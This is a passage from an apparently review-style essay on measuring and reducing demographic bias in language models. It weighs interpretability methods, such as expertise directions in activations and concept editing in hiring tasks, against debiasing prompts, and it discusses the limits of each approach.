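Access to activations can also reveal differences that never appear in the output. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents a person's expertise. They averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences by novices. They then scored the expertise in a new text by how far its activations lay in this direction.

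Researchers tested three small open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, on work-related questions from users who described themselves, for example as a woman or as having a low income. Gemma-2-2B's expertise score was higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B's was high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers varied with income but hardly with race or gender. When users also stated a relevant occupation, the differences in expertise scores generally shrank.

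To show that the direction can affect decisions, Fuentes and Mueller pushed the activations along it during a hiring task with 111 IT résumés. Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate was 49.6% without any change, 74.6% when they pushed towards expertise and 24.8% when they pushed the other way.

The researchers conclude that tests of behaviour can miss biases inside a model. Their evidence supports this for the work-related questions, but not for hiring. According to the main text, internal signals in the hiring task differ between groups while hiring rates do not. In the appendix, however, the expertise scores don't differ significantly between groups either. The hiring rates are also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 9 points for each group in Gemma-2-2B, so a modest gap could have gone unnoticed.

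If a strong push along a direction inside the model changes the hiring rate by 25 points, that doesn't show that the much smaller natural differences between groups affect anyone. The direction also may not represent competence in every task, because Llama-3-8B often gave rejected candidates higher expertise scores than accepted ones. A difference inside a model is a reason to test more contexts, but it isn't by itself evidence of unequal treatment.

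### Limits of internal methods

These methods require the weights, so an employer who uses a closed model can't apply them. The model's developer could, but outsiders would then have to trust the developer or obtain deeper access.

The methods also assume that a model represents an attribute along a straight line. An edit along one direction does not remove information about gender that the model stores in another form. An attribute with many values, such as ethnicity, may need several directions, but Karvonen and Marks considered only Black and White candidates and only men and women. They also report that an earlier study with similar methods roughly halved racial bias in two small models, but that the edit worked poorly when the prompt was reworded.

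Affine concept editing is also hard to limit to decisions where the attribute is irrelevant, because it changes the activations for every word of every text. A prompt, by contrast, can include an exception for decisions such as a zolpidem dose. The edited direction may also encode other information that correlates with the attribute in the texts used to find it, such as occupation.

Full access to a model does not guarantee a single correct explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a tiny network that computes XOR, the function in the counterexample to Li and colleagues' theorem. The researchers could inspect and change every part of the network, yet they found many different sets of components that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each set. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem affects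 research on models' inner workings in general.

Internal evidence can still narrow the possibilities. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that different activations would distinguish two models that behave the same, but it doesn't claim that current tools can provide strong guarantees. Someone deciding whether to use a model may only need to know that an edit removes the gap in many realistic contexts, even if the explanation is uncertain.

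### The case for prompts

A user can write a debiasing prompt in minutes, apply it to a closed model and withdraw it if it causes problems. The prompt adds little to the cost of each decision, and because anyone can read it, it is easier to discuss than a direction in a model's activations.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) compared prompts with further training as remedies for bias against dialects. When a model compared texts directly, prompts reduced the bias, in some cases more than training did. But the effect of prompts varied more with the wording and with randomness in the model's answers.

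Prompts may also become more effective as models improve, since a more capable model should follow complicated instructions better. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) supports this. It tested four prompting methods on five sizes of Qwen2.5, and their average results improved steadily with size, while the results of three training methods stayed about the same.

The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026) asked three larger models to answer again and remove bias from their answers. Bias did not consistently fall with model size, and one of the two 70B models had the highest average bias. The models come from different families and differ in more than size, so this comparison is weaker than the one within Qwen2.5. In realistic tasks, the instruction that Hoffstedde and colleagues added to Japanese job applications barely reduced the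 gender gap, and Tan and colleagues found that asking for a rationale had mixed effects across 18 models.

Newer models may be less biased to begin with, so a smaller gap in one doesn't show that prompts have improved. Gao and colleagues found no significant race or gender gap in GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, even though they used no debiasing prompt. Ul Haq and colleagues' results for the GPT-6 models may reflect the same trend, but random variation makes them harder to interpret.

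Researchers could test whether prompts are becoming more effective by running the same realistic cases on successive models from one developer, with and without the same instruction, and comparing the share of the gap the instruction removes. They would first need cases in which the newest model still shows a gap. Karvonen and Marks's company descriptions and strict selection rules would be a good place to start.
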